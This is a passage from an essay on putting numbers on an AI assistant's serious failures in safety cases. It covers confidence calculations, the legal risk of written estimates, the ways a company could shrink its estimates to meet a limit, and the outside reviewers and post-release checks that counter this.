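A single number such as 3,650 may make the company seem to know more than it does. Barrett and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven elements, but to be 95% confident in all of it, they needed 99.3% confidence in each element. They doubt that experts could be that confident when judging an uncertain future, and they warn that the calculated confidence in a complete safety case could fall to zero. They therefore see such calculations as more useful for comparing options than for establishing how safe a system is.

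Their warning applies most strongly to new kinds of attack, where developers have no past cases to count. Developers can count ordinary failures, and even a rough count may settle a decision. In the running example, three failures in 30 million conversations are compatible with a rate as low as about 1 in 37 million, using the same 95% standard as for the upper bound. Even that rate would mean about 1,000 serious failures a year, well over the limit of 400, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

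A rounded estimate with a range is more honest than a word such as "low", which hides the uncertainty because one manager might take it to mean five failures a year and another 5,000. If the company has no reasonable basis for an estimate, as may be the case for some catastrophes, it should write "no reliable estimate" and explain why, because readers might take a blank to mean zero.

### Written estimates in court

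Lawyers may advise against writing down the expected number of injuries. In a lawsuit, the estimate could help prove that the company knew its assistant would hurt people. A record of rejected safeguards could be even more damaging. Few juries would sympathise with a company that had refused to pay for the pharmacists' dose checks described earlier, which would cost $11,000 for each serious failure prevented.

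The company may have to defend that choice in court, which is another reason to pay for the checks. Avoiding the calculation gives it limited protection, because its test results and traffic figures probably exist in other documents, and an expert witness could multiply them. Feakins and colleagues point out that a written risk assessment can help a developer show that it took the right precautions at the right time.

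Still, a company that writes honest estimates may face more legal risk than a competitor that writes none. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to produce the same statement. Lawmakers could also bar plaintiffs from using the estimates in court. That might make companies more candid, but it would deprive people injured by an assistant of useful evidence.

### Estimates adjusted to meet the limit

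A company that must stay below a limit could lower its estimate without inventing any data. For example, it could narrow the definition of a serious failure, leave out business accounts, raise the grader's threshold for flagging a failure, forecast less traffic, and assume that a new filter will work well. Each choice might seem reasonable by itself, but if each reduced the estimate by 36%, all five together would lower it from 3,650 to 392, just under the limit of 400.

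Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. A one-page statement could easily become an example, because it has little room to explain its assumptions. The company can make this less likely by setting the definitions, grading instructions and limit before it sees any results. If it changes one of them later, the statement should show the total under both the old and new versions.

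Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside reviewers whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case. For the one-page statement, these reviewers could recalculate the total with less favourable assumptions and report which assumptions would push it over the limit. They would need the underlying data, since they can't detect a convenient definition of failure from the final number.

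The company can also compare each estimate with the failures it finds after release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for ChatGPT. A long run of low estimates suggests a bias, though a single one may be bad luck. If the true counts have usually been about twice the estimates, managers should double the next estimate before comparing it with the limit. They can do this only if the company keeps its old statements and counts failures the same way each time.
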